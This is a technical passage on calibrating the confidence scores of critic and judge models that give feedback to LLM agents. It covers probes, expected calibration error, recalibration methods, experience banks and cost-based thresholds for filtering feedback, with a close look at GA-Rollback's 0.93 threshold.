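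Adding a second model helps less than it would if the two failed independently. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 consistent errors, compared with about 45 expected from independent failures. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that models from different families agreed on false claims almost as often as models from the same family (8.9% against 9.8%). Tan and colleagues report a more encouraging result for older models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave a wrong answer.

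### Trained classifiers

A developer with labelled examples can train a classifier to output a probability. Radharapu and colleagues used a linear probe, which takes the judge model's internal activations, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. They trained it on 4,000 verdicts labelled right (1) or wrong (0), using activations from a middle layer at the last token. Training minimised the average squared difference between the prediction and the label. A prediction of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 if the verdict is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so training discourages unjustified confidence.

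The probe needs only one run of the judge, so it uses about a tenth as much compute as a ten-run vote. But it needs access to the judge's activations, and it may need retraining whenever the judge changes.

A classifier learns to predict its labels, and labels for agents often describe the whole run, as they did for Vasudev and colleagues' critic. *E-valuator* (2025) notes that developers typically treat a verifier's score for a step as the probability that the final output will be correct, which is different from the probability that the feedback on that step is right.

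### How the scores compare in judge models

Tian et al. and Radharapu et al. both used JudgeBench, a benchmark in which a judge model reads two answers and must pick the correct one. Both report expected calibration error (ECE), which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy within each group. A judge that always states 90% confidence and is right 65% of the time has an ECE of 25 points.

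Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on 350 pairs of answers. GPT-4.1 picked the correct answer about 63% of the time. Its ECE was 26 points for stated confidence, 35 for the share of ten runs that agreed, and 34 for the probability of the verdict token. For DeepSeek-R1 the order was reversed, with about 12 points for stated confidence and 7 for each of the others. The team had both stated and token-based scores for eight models, and stated confidence had the lower ECE in six. Stated confidence may run high, but token probabilities often run higher. (Several of the weaker models did worse than guessing would on a two-way choice, so their figures deserve less weight.)

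Radharapu and colleagues report both discrimination and calibration. The J1 models in the table are versions fine-tuned for judging.

| Judge | AUROC: perplexity | AUROC: stated | AUROC: probe | ECE: stated | ECE: ten votes | ECE: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 18.8 | 17.1 | 11.9 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 26.3 | 25.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 70B | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 14.5 | 22.4 | 7.7 |
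| J1 Llama 70B | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 15.5 | 18.2 | 7.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 10.7 | 19.8 | 5.9 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 11.3 | 10.5 | 4.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 12.7 | 10.0 | 12.6 |

For most judges, the probe's calibration error was roughly half that of stated confidence, but the probe was hardly better at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones. That ranking determines how many false alarms a filter lets through for a given number of useful corrections. Better calibration makes a threshold easier to choose, but it doesn't improve that trade-off. Perplexity was close to chance for four of the seven judges and worse than chance for GPT-OSS.

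The probe also lost its calibration advantage on RewardBench, an easier benchmark, where its ECE was higher than stated confidence's for nearly every judge. The judges were usually right on this benchmark, so their habitually high confidence happened to match their accuracy.

These results don't establish whether stated or token-based confidence is better in general. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which one looks better can depend on the method of measurement, even when the answers are the same.

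### When a model's probabilities are unavailable

Token probabilities aren't available for many commercial models. According to Qi and colleagues, Anthropic provided none for its Claude models as of March 2026, and OpenAI withheld them for its reasoning models whenever reasoning was switched on. Developers can't compute either token-based score for such models, and they can't use a probe without the model's activations. They can still ask for a stated confidence, count votes or train a classifier on the critic's text.

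VERDI is a classifier of this last kind. It measures features of the critic's written analysis, such as the share of reasoning steps that agree with the verdict and the share of quotations that appear in the source, and combines them into a probability with logistic regression. On the three public datasets, its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.80 for GPT-5.4-mini, whose token probabilities were unavailable.

Some of these features may suit fact-checkers better than critics of agents. In one of the team's examples, a judge rejects a text because one of its three claims is false. VERDI treats the two true claims as a sign of mixed evidence and lowers the judge's confidence score, although one false claim justifies the rejection. A critic that finds one bad step among twenty good ones would score even lower.

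Another option is to have an open-weight model read the text and train a probe on that model's activations. Tan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, using the difficult set of consistent errors. A probe on Qwen's own activations had an AUROC of 0.83, and one on Llama-3.1-70B's activations as it read the same answers had 0.87. The same approach might work for a commercial critic's feedback, but the experiment covered only answers to questions.

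### Two hard cases

Suppose the agent compared kettle prices on a page missing from the critic's input, and the critic writes, in ordinary language, that the agent never compared them. The average token probability will be high because the sentence is predictable. The verdict probability will probably be high too, since "Incorrect" follows naturally from the analysis. Repeated runs will agree because the page is missing from the input every time. VERDI's check for contradictions may also find none, because the critique is consistent. On FEVER, 59% of the judge's errors came with an analysis in which at least 80% of the steps agreed with the verdict.

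If the agent really did skip the comparison, the critic might write, "Kettle bought blind: nothing in the log sets its price against another." This is correct, but the odd wording lowers the average token probability, so a filter might withhold the feedback. Plainer wording would raise the score without making the feedback more accurate. A vote count wouldn't have this problem, because it compares verdicts rather than words. The verdict probability would also avoid it if the critic gives its verdict before the explanation.

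The average token probability therefore fails in both cases. The other scores are less affected by unusual wording, but none can reliably detect the missing page unless the system checks for it.

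## Calibration: making a score mean what it says

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often feedback with that score is right, so about 80% of the feedback that scores 0.8 is right. In symbols, P(right | score = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.8 then withholds feedback that has less than an 80% chance of being right. If the score is uncalibrated, feedback at that threshold could have a chance of being right that is far from 80%.

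### Measuring calibration

Few pieces of feedback have exactly the same score, so the definition is hard to check directly. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, follow earlier work in sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE), the measure in the earlier comparison of judge models, weights each bin's gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

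ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

Suppose a critic writes 100 critiques. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 42 of those (70%) are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 22 of those (55%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05. Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its group's share of the critiques, so it is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

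The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Training the linear probe minimised this same quantity. The critic's Brier score is 0.25, the same as it would be if its confidence were always 0.5.

ECE can be zero even when a critic's scores are useless to a filter, which is a well-known weakness. In the example, 64 of the 100 critiques are right, so a critic that always reports 0.64 has an ECE of zero, but a filter would have to pass all of its critiques or none. Such scores lack sharpness, meaning that they don't spread out from the average. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, and Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, both warn about this and report the Brier score alongside ECE.

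The table compares several sets of scores for the same 100 critiques.

| Scores for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.60 (original) | 0.14 | 0.250 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 and 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.227 | 0.58 |
| 0.70 and 0.55 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.58 |
| 0.64 for everything | 0 | 0.230 | 0.50 |

The original scores are the sharpest, but they imply a difference between the groups that is twice the real one. The scores in the third row are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier score is only slightly better than the constant's because the critic barely distinguishes its right critiques from its wrong ones.

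For agents, calibration also depends on whether it is measured per step or per run. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues that ECE over single steps suits long tasks poorly, since one bad step can ruin a run however well calibrated the others are. It instead gives each run the last, average or lowest of its step scores and compares that with whether the run succeeded. This suits a critic that predicts whether a run will fail, but not a filter that checks whether a particular complaint is true.

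### Four ways to recalibrate a score

Recalibration changes a critic's scores without changing the critic itself. A developer collects some of the critic's feedback, labels each piece right or wrong, and fits a function that turns the raw score into a probability that the feedback is right.

**Temperature scaling** fits one number, T. It converts the score to log-odds, divides by T and converts back. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. With T = 2, the odds become their square root, 3 to 1, which is a score of 0.75. A score of 0.6 becomes 0.55. These are the scores in the second row of the table, so temperature scaling cuts the ECE from 0.14 to 0.03. But it never moves a score across 0.5, so if the critiques at 0.6 had been right only 40% of the time, no value of T would have corrected their scores.

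**Platt scaling** multiplies the log-odds by a fitted number *a* and adds a second fitted number *b*, which makes it a logistic regression on the score. In the example, *a* = 0.36 and *b* = 0.05 turn 0.9 into 0.70 and 0.6 into 0.55, as in the third row. Adding *b* lets it correct a critic that is too confident across the whole scale. It can't correct a more irregular pattern, such as overconfidence at 0.6 and 0.9 but not in between.

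**Histogram binning** replaces each score with the share of correct feedback in its bin, so it also gives 0.70 and 0.55 here. **Isotonic regression** does much the same but learns the bin boundaries, while ensuring that the output never falls as the raw score rises. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) counts learned boundaries as an advantage over fixed-width bins because they can adapt to the data. If the critiques at 0.9 had been right less often than those at 0.6, isotonic regression would have merged the two groups and given them the same score.

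| Method | What it fits | Labels needed | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | Fewest, often about 100 | Scores are on the wrong side of 0.5 |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | About 100 | The error varies irregularly along the scale |
| Histogram binning | One rate per bin | Dozens per bin | Bins are sparse or too wide |
| Isotonic regression | Bin edges and rates | Usually several hundred or more | It fits noise in small samples |

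The label counts are rough, but sampling error explains the pattern. If a developer spreads 100 labels over ten bins, each bin has about ten labels, and an observed rate of 70% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, which is as large as the calibration error in the example.

Guo and colleagues found that simple methods usually did best even with far more labels, between roughly 900 and 25,000 for most of their datasets. For one image classifier, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, compared with 2.7% for histogram binning and 5.0% for isotonic regression. A method with thousands of parameters raised it to 25.5%. The differences were smaller for text, and isotonic regression did best on film reviews. They tested classifiers from 2017, and a language model's scores may be wrong in less regular ways.

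Agnihotri and Kapoor offer more recent evidence from a judge of single reasoning steps. Their company, FuturixAI, adapted this judge to output probabilities directly. Platt scaling with 100 labelled maths solutions (about 490 steps in all) reduced its ECE on steps from 0.073 to 0.011. The same method reduced the ECE of an ordinary judge, which was built on the same base model and used token probabilities, from 0.211 to 0.015. The two judges were then almost equally well calibrated, but their AUROCs stayed at 0.972 and 0.940.

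### What rescaling can't change

Those AUROCs stayed the same because Platt scaling preserves the order of the scores as long as *a* is positive. Temperature scaling does too when there are only two outcomes, right and wrong.

In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.75 passed five of the ten pieces of feedback, and four of those five were right. Temperature scaling with T = 2 turns a score of 0.75 into 0.63, so a threshold of 0.63 on the new scores passes the same five pieces. If the developer forgets to lower the threshold from 0.75, only the top two pieces pass. Both are right, so precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 33%. This change comes from the stricter threshold rather than better calibration, since a threshold of 0.90 on the old scores would have passed the same two pieces.

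Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study classifiers that may decline to answer. They prove that changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect accuracy at any given share of accepted predictions, because the classifier still accepts the same ones. Recalibrating a filter's scores in this way therefore can't improve the best available trade-off between precision and recall.

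Some methods don't strictly follow this rule. Temperature scaling can slightly reorder scores when there are more than two options, for example when a critic picks which of twelve steps is wrong. Binning can make the filter worse, because all the feedback in a bin gets the same score and the filter can no longer distinguish between those items. Isotonic regression also creates ties, though only between neighbouring scores.

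A better ranking needs information that the original score leaves out. Suppose the complaints a critic scores at 0.8 are right 90% of the time for code and 50% for shopping. A single calibration curve would give them all the same score, but separate curves would give 0.9 and 0.5, so the filter could pass the code complaints and withhold the others. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on images, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the trade-off largely unchanged, while averaging five separately trained networks improved both.

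They also suggest training a second model to predict when the first is wrong. If it predicts errors better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking can be improved.

### Models that score single reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning. Developers often read these scores, like those of other step verifiers, as the chance of a correct final answer. Park and colleagues found that process reward models' scores tend to be too high, especially on hard problems and for weak models. This is partly because the chance of success depends on which model continues the reasoning, and the process reward model's input doesn't identify that model.

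One calibration method retrains the last layer of a process reward model to predict how often a language model will reach the correct answer from a partial solution. To make the training labels, researchers had the language model complete each partial solution to 500 maths questions many times and counted how often the answer was correct. The retrained model outputs several quantiles of this rate rather than a single number. The true rate should exceed the 10% quantile about nine times out of ten, so a cautious developer can use that figure.

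The table shows ECE for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the study's main process reward model, on two sets of problems. MATH500 resembles the training questions, and AIME is a much harder competition.

| Model doing the reasoning | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
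| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The 0.004 error is weak evidence of good calibration, because Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of AIME problems and a model that always predicted failure would also score close to zero. On a stricter measure that gives every bin equal weight, its error after retraining was 0.131. By that measure, calibration on MATH500 got slightly worse for the two Qwen models in the table.

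Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning often helped with weak models, whose scores were too high nearly everywhere, but these methods generally failed on AIME. Each applies the same curve to every problem, whereas the retrained model can also adjust for the kind of question and how far the reasoning has progressed.

Park and colleagues used the scores to decide how many attempts a problem needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then log(1 − C) / log(1 − p) attempts give a chance C of at least one success. For C = 0.99, 2 attempts are enough if p is 0.9, but 13 are needed if p is 0.3, so an overconfident score makes the system stop far too early. Llama-3.1-8B solved 46.6% of MATH500 problems with one attempt and 64.4% with 64. With uncalibrated scores, it made barely more than one attempt on average and solved 46.7%. With calibrated scores, it solved 62.2%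 using 36% of the full number of attempts.

### The Critic Experience Bank

All of these methods need labelled data in advance. The Critic Experience Bank (Zeng et al., July 2026) instead has the critic learn from an agent's earlier runs, without changing the model. Before the agent takes an action, the critic estimates the chance that the action will advance the task. A low score serves as a warning, with confidence equal to one minus the score.

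After each run, a language model reads the whole record five times, labeling every step productive or unproductive each time, and the system keeps the majority label. The system stores each step along with the task, a summary of the situation, what happened next, the label, and the critic's original score. When the agent proposes a new action, the system looks for past steps with similar wording. It adds the two closest productive steps and the two closest unproductive ones to the critic's prompt to show where the critic's earlier scores were overconfident. The critic also receives a flag if the agent is repeating a recent action.

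Zeng and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Next on four benchmarks: recorded web tasks (Mind2Web), live web tasks, phone apps (AMEX) and shell commands. In all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the bank had the best or joint-best ECE, Brier score and AUROC among the methods that needed no training. Its largest gain was with GPT-4.1 on shell commands, where its ECE was 0.181, 54% lower than the next best method's 0.392. Apart from one tie, the smallest improvement was 7%.

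The scores were still far from calibrated. ECE ranged from 0.161 to 0.319, so even the best result was worse than the 0.14 in the worked example. AUROC ranged from 0.635 to 0.776.

On Mind2Web, the bank also had a worse Brier score than a constant would have had. There, 19.4% of GPT-5.4's actions counted as productive, so a critic that always output 0.194 would have had a Brier score of 0.156, compared with the bank's 0.206. Choosing that constant requires labels, which the bank doesn't need, and a constant can't rank actions. But a developer who has some labels should probably recalibrate the bank's scores rather than use them unchanged.

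The picture changes with the definition of a productive action. The Mind2Web labels count an action as wrong if it differs from a reference solution, even when it would also have worked. Zeng and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 relabel the steps more leniently. By these labels 31.7% of the actions were productive, a constant would score 0.217, and the bank scored 0.159. The bank also kept the best AUROC in all twelve combinations. (GPT-5.4 was one of the three critics too, so its labels aren't fully independent of the scores they test.)

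Removing parts of the system shows what it depends on. These figures are for GPT-5.4 on Mind2Web.

| Version | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.176 | 0.704 |
| No flag for repeated actions | 0.193 | 0.695 |
| One hindsight reading instead of five | 0.204 | 0.676 |
| Random past steps | 0.218 | 0.682 |
| Productive steps only | 0.241 | 0.671 |
| No bank | 0.318 | 0.672 |

The bank improves calibration much more than ranking. Examples of failure matter more than close matches. Even random past steps lower ECE by 0.10, perhaps because they give the critic information about how often actions fail.

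The quality of the hindsight labels also matters, but how much depends on the task. When Zeng and colleagues replaced them with the benchmark's own labels, ECE on Mind2Web fell only from 0.176 to 0.169, so the hindsight labels had already achieved 95% of the possible gain, compared with 61% on AMEX. The bank also starts empty, so early tasks benefit little. The method requires a moderate amount of extra computation, since past steps take up 644 of about 2,061 input tokens per call and each finished run is read five times.

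In a further test on 1,613 Mind2Web steps, the agent reconsidered the lowest-scoring quarter of its actions after a generic message that a reviewer had flagged them. The share of correct actions rose from 18.3% to 23.4%. It would have risen to 19.7% if the agent had reconsidered a random quarter instead, and to 23.6% if the critic had known which actions were wrong. Each step was tested separately, so the result doesn't show how many more tasks the agent would have completed.

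### Training a model on critiques of its confidence

In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model to judge its own stated confidence. The model answers 2,000 questions and states its confidence in each answer. GPT-4o compares the model's reasoning with a reference solution and writes a critique of the confidence, for example that 50% was too high and 20% would be more reasonable. The model then learns to write such critiques. The idea is that it's easier to say whether a model's confidence was too high or too low than to say exactly what it should have been.

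This worked best on questions that take several steps of reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of such questions with yes-or-no answers, the ECE of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 0.261 to 0.176 and its AUROC rose from 0.559 to 0.630. But the model's accuracy also rose by 8.3 points, almost as much as the 8.5-point drop in ECE. Much of the improvement in calibration may therefore come from the model answering more questions correctly while its confidence stayed just as high.

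On altered maths problems, ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.432, better than GPT-4o's 0.526. But the AUROC was 0.328, so the model was still more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A filter using those confidence scores would keep the wrong items. On questions about single facts, the training made no real difference.

Prompting a model to criticise its own confidence, without training, did little for maths and tended to worsen calibration on factual questions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, expected calibration error on single facts rose from 0.195 to 0.238. The training carried over better, with models trained on StrategyQA about as well calibrated on the maths problems as models trained on maths. Zong and colleagues tested models' confidence in their own answers, so a critic would need similar training on its verdicts about another model's work.

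### Why calibration decays

A recalibrated score can become misleading when the actor changes, even if the critic stays the same. Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong steps and 10% of right ones. If the actor gets 40% of its steps wrong, the critic flags 32 wrong steps and 6 right ones out of every 100, so 84% of its flags are correct. If the developer then switches to an actor that gets only 10% of its steps wrong, the critic flags 8 wrong steps and 9 right ones, and only 47% of its flags are correct. Scores fitted to the old actor would be far too high, and the filter would pass many more false alarms than the developer expects.

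Agnihotri and Kapoor saw something similar when they used their judge to train a small model. On maths problems of mixed difficulty, the judge's scores were slightly too low. On problems that the small model mostly failed, they averaged 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were correct.

A change of task can also change which errors a critic can detect. Fitting the same judge's scores on maths still left an ECE of 0.142 on code. The judge read the code without running it, so it couldn't detect failures on unusual inputs. Another 100 labels from code reduced the ECE to 0.090.

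A calibration fitted to one critic may not suit another. Calibrating FuturixAI's judge on maths labels lowered its ECE in all four other subjects, but calibrating the ordinary judge on the same labels raised its ECE in all four, from 0.199 to 0.300 in the worst case. Developers should therefore expect to recalibrate when they replace or update a critic.

Calibration sometimes decays only for particular agents. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) applied predictors of whether a coding agent's run would succeed to agents they hadn't been trained on. It found no broad loss of calibration across ten agents, but predictions of success for GPT-5-mini were persistently too high by about 14 points, and predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were too high by about 11. An average over all ten agents would have hidden both errors.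 The errors remained after correcting for differences in how often the agents succeed, so their cause was different from the one in the example above.

Recalibrating on fresh labels can fix the meaning of the scores, but it can't repair a ranking that has also got worse. Rabanser and Papernot found that classifiers became worse at separating their right answers from their wrong ones as the data moved further from their training data.

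### Where the labels come from

The best labels come from exact checkers, which few agent tasks have. People can label feedback instead, but *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) points out that every example requires a full agent run, with its model calls and tool use, and someone to evaluate it. The two methods that need only about 100 labels are therefore attractive.

If the environment can return to an earlier state, repeated attempts can replace a human judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested their judge this way on 800 failed maths solutions. The small model retried each solution four times from just before the step that the judge had flagged and four times from just after it. It succeeded 13.3% of the time from before the step and 6.9% from after it, which suggests that many of the flagged steps were real mistakes. There was no such drop around randomly chosen steps. When success is this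 rare, four attempts are too few to show whether a particular step was a mistake, so labelling individual complaints would need many more attempts.

Hindsight labels, like those in the Critic Experience Bank, require neither people nor a resettable environment, but they work best when later events expose the critic's mistake. If a critic wrongly reports that an agent missed a step, and nothing later in the record contradicts it, a second model that reads the same record may well make the same error. Recalibrating on such labels would then treat the critic's confidence in that error as justified.

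Wherever the labels come from, they have to include feedback that the filter withheld. A developer who labels only the feedback that reached the actor has no data below the threshold and can't tell whether the filter is discarding good corrections.

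## Choosing the threshold

A calibrated score shows how likely a piece of feedback is to be right, but the threshold for passing it depends on the actor. The filter can pass nearly everything if the actor recovers easily from false alarms, but it has to be strict if the actor abandons good work at the first objection.

### The cost rule

Suppose right feedback raises the actor's chance of completing the task by G, and wrong feedback lowers it by L. Acting on any feedback also costs k, for example because it uses up steps. If the feedback has a probability p of being right, passing it changes the chance of success on average by

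pG − (1 − p)L − k

Withholding it changes nothing, so the filter should pass the feedback when this number is above zero. Rearranging gives

p > (L + k) / (G + L)

With G = 0.3 and k = 0, the threshold is 0.40 if L is 0.2, and 0.67 if L is 0.6. Passing the agent feedback that is as likely to be right as wrong raises its chance of success by 5 percentage points when L is 0.2, and lowers it by 15 when L is 0.6.

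| G | L | k | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

An actor that makes poor use of good advice (G = 0.1) needs as strict a filter as one that is harmed a lot by bad advice (L = 0.6). When k is as large as G, even feedback that is certain to be right isn't worth passing on. k should include only the overhead added by passing the feedback on, not the overhead of writing it, because the critic has already written it by the time the filter scores it.

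*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the general principle behind this rule, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) applies the principle to two kinds of error. Its threshold is the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative, which is the rule above with k = 0. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, Vasudev and colleagues (2026) derive a threshold of the same form for interrupting an agent. Intervention helps on average when p > d/(r + d), where p is the chance that a run fails without intervention, r is the rate at which intervention rescues failing runs, and d is the rate at which it ruins successful ones. They recommend a small pilot to measure r and d before deployment.

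The rule can also be used in reverse to check a threshold that somebody chose by intuition. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, which is about medical tests, gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, when k = 0, a threshold of t implies that wrong feedback does t/(1 − t) times as much harm as right feedback does good, so a threshold of 0.9 implies nine times as much.

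Earlier studies suggest rough values of G and L for feedback on finished work. Luo and colleagues' command-line agents repaired about 49% of the errors they caught. Those solutions would otherwise have failed, so G is about 0.49. In Andrade and colleagues' web tasks, about one false alarm in nine turned a correct result into a failure, so L is about 0.11. An actor with both rates would have a threshold of only 0.18, although this is a rough estimate because the rates come from different agents and tasks. With the same L, the threshold would be 0.32 for the command-line agent that repaired the smallest share of its detected errors (24%) and 0.13 for the one that repaired the largest (76%). A threshold that suits one actor may therefore not suit another, even with the same critic.

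### Assumptions behind the rule

*To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on cost-sensitive decisions, notes that a threshold based on costs requires calibrated probabilities, not scores that merely rank the cases. The critic described earlier gave a confidence of 0.9 to critiques that were right 70% of the time. With G = 0.3 and L = 0.9, the threshold is 0.75, so the filter passes these critiques even though each one lowers the chance of success by 6 percentage points on average.

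A developer who can't calibrate the scores can try many thresholds on a set of tasks and keep the one with the best results. The scores only need to rank the feedback decently, and the developer doesn't have to estimate G and L. But this method takes many tasks, plus separate ones to test the chosen threshold.

The rule also treats G and L as known constants, but in practice they vary from case to case. A correct complaint is useless if the actor can no longer fix the mistake. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured this kind of variation in ALFWorld by replaying agents to chosen points and trying each available action from there: carrying on, handing over to an expert, or quitting. When the predicted chance of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. High-risk cases that the expert could rescue had similar scores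 to those already lost, so no threshold could separate them. A handover is a much stronger intervention than a critique, but a feedback filter has the same difficulty.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) traces the problem back to Chow's rule of 1970. Chow considered a classifier that can decline to answer for a fixed penalty λ, and showed that it should answer whenever its probability of being right is at least 1 − λ. A single threshold is optimal there because the penalty for declining is always the same. In general, a single threshold is optimal only if the benefit of intervening rises steadily with the risk of failure. That can easily be false for agents. Of two runs that are equally likely to fail, one might need only a simple clarifying question while the other might be impossible to rescue.

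A developer who knows which cases have a higher G or L can improve the filter by setting separate thresholds for them. For instance, the filter could require more confidence in a critique that would make the actor discard an hour of work than in one that would make it reread a page.

Finally, the rule considers each piece of feedback separately, but steps affect one another. GA-Rollback allows six rollbacks per task, so using one on a doubtful complaint early on leaves fewer for later mistakes. The true k therefore rises as rollbacks are used up. G can change too. Lin and colleagues point out that an irreversible action can close off ways of recovering, so help is worth most before it happens. False alarms also accumulate. If a filter lets through false alarms on just 2% of correct steps, and the false alarms are independent, about a third of flawless 20-step runs will have at least one (1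 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33).

### How Li and colleagues chose 0.93

GA-Rollback directly tests a confidence threshold on a critic's feedback, scoring each critique by its average token probability. The main experiments use three models from 2024 (Llama-3.1-8B, GLM4-9B and Qwen2.5-14B), each serving as both actor and critic with different prompts.

Li and colleagues found their threshold by trial rather than deriving it from costs. They ran GLM4-9B and Qwen2.5-14B on WebShop and ALFWorld and collected the critic's scores, which roughly followed a bell curve. They then varied the threshold across the range of scores in steps of 0.01 and measured the success rate at each setting. The success rate was fairly low without a filter and peaked at thresholds of 0.93 and 0.98. A threshold of 0.93 removed the low-scoring tail and passed most of the feedback, while 0.98 passed only the highest-scoring feedback.

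One reason for choosing 0.93 was that it was close to the best setting for both models. The other was efficiency, since at 0.98 the filter discards much of the feedback and wastes the computation used to write it. The efficiency argument is weaker than it looks, because lowering the threshold doesn't reduce the computation needed to write feedback, and it causes more rollbacks, which also use computation. With Qwen2.5-14B, the full system used about 34,000 tokens and 116 seconds per WebShop task, compared with 5,400 tokens and 22 seconds for the actor alone.

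Average token probability doesn't estimate whether the critic's complaint is true, so these thresholds don't show how the harm of wrong feedback compares with the benefit of right feedback. If the scores were calibrated probabilities, a threshold of 0.93 would imply that wrong feedback does 13 times as much harm as right feedback does good, and 0.98 would imply a ratio of 49. Li and colleagues ran the critic at a low temperature (0.1), so it nearly always wrote its most likely next token, which probably helps explain why the useful thresholds are so near the top of the scale. A critic with a different writing style could produce a different range of scores, and a threshold of 0.93 might then withhold almost all of its feedback or almost none.

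The two peaks may be partly noise. With a good score, raising the threshold first removes mostly wrong feedback and then mostly right feedback, so the total benefit normally rises and falls once. With little data, a few cases can split the peak in two. In the earlier example of ten pieces of feedback, with G = 0.3 and L = 0.6, the total benefit is 0.6 at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.89 but zero at 0.87, because one wrong critique scores 0.88.

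### How much the filter added

Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B as the actor and removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed. The results cover all three conditions needed to judge a filter.

| Benchmark | Tasks | No critic | Unfiltered feedback | Filtered feedback | Extra tasks with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 500 | 5.4% | 15.4% | 17.2% | 9 |
| ALFWorld | 134 | 78.3% | 82.8% | 88.1% | 7 |
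| WebShop | 500 | 34.0% | 37.2% | 41.2% | 20 |

Feedback helped on all three benchmarks even without a filter. On Game of 24, nearly all of the improvement came from the unfiltered critic. On ALFWorld and WebShop, adding the filter helped slightly more than adding the unfiltered critic had.

But the gaps are small for this number of tasks. If we treat the filtered and unfiltered runs as separate samples, none of the three gaps exceeds about 1.3 standard errors. All three are in the same direction, which is some evidence that the filter helps, and a task-by-task comparison might be more sensitive. Still, the paper's figures for the complete system vary by a similar amount between comparisons. On ALFWorld, its success rate is 89.6% in the main results and 88.1% in this comparison, a difference of two tasks. On Game of 24, it is 17.2% here and 18.4% in a comparison with a search method, a difference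 of 1.2 points, which is two thirds of the filter's apparent gain.

The way the threshold was chosen probably also inflates the filter's reported gain. Li and colleagues chose 0.93 based on success rates on ALFWorld and WebShop, then reported the gain on the same benchmarks, and they mention no separate tasks for tuning. A success rate of about 40% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 2.2 points. If ten thresholds were equally good and their results were independent, the best would appear about 3 points better than average by luck. The actual inflation should be smaller, because every threshold is tested on the same tasks and many thresholds pass much of the same feedback. Li and colleagues did not use Game of 24 to choose the threshold, so it is the fairest test of 0.93, and it shows the smallest gain.

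Zhang and colleagues' ALFWorld experiment gives an idea of how much such tuning can matter. They measured regret, the average utility lost compared with the best available action. A rule based on a failure score had a regret of 0.506 when they chose its thresholds on validation data, and 0.275 when they chose both the thresholds and the order of the actions using the test outcomes. Some of that difference comes from the validation sets, which had only 4 to 20 cases per run and so produced poor thresholds. A developer with a few dozen labelled cases would face the same problem.

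One safeguard is to fix the candidate thresholds in advance. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) chose five between 0.5 and 0.9 before compiling any results. Unlike GA-Rollback, one of its methods requires more than an average confidence over all the claims in an answer. The critical claims must also average at least 0.65, and each must score at least 0.40. A similar minimum for critiques could withhold one that is fluent throughout but with low confidence about which step was wrong.

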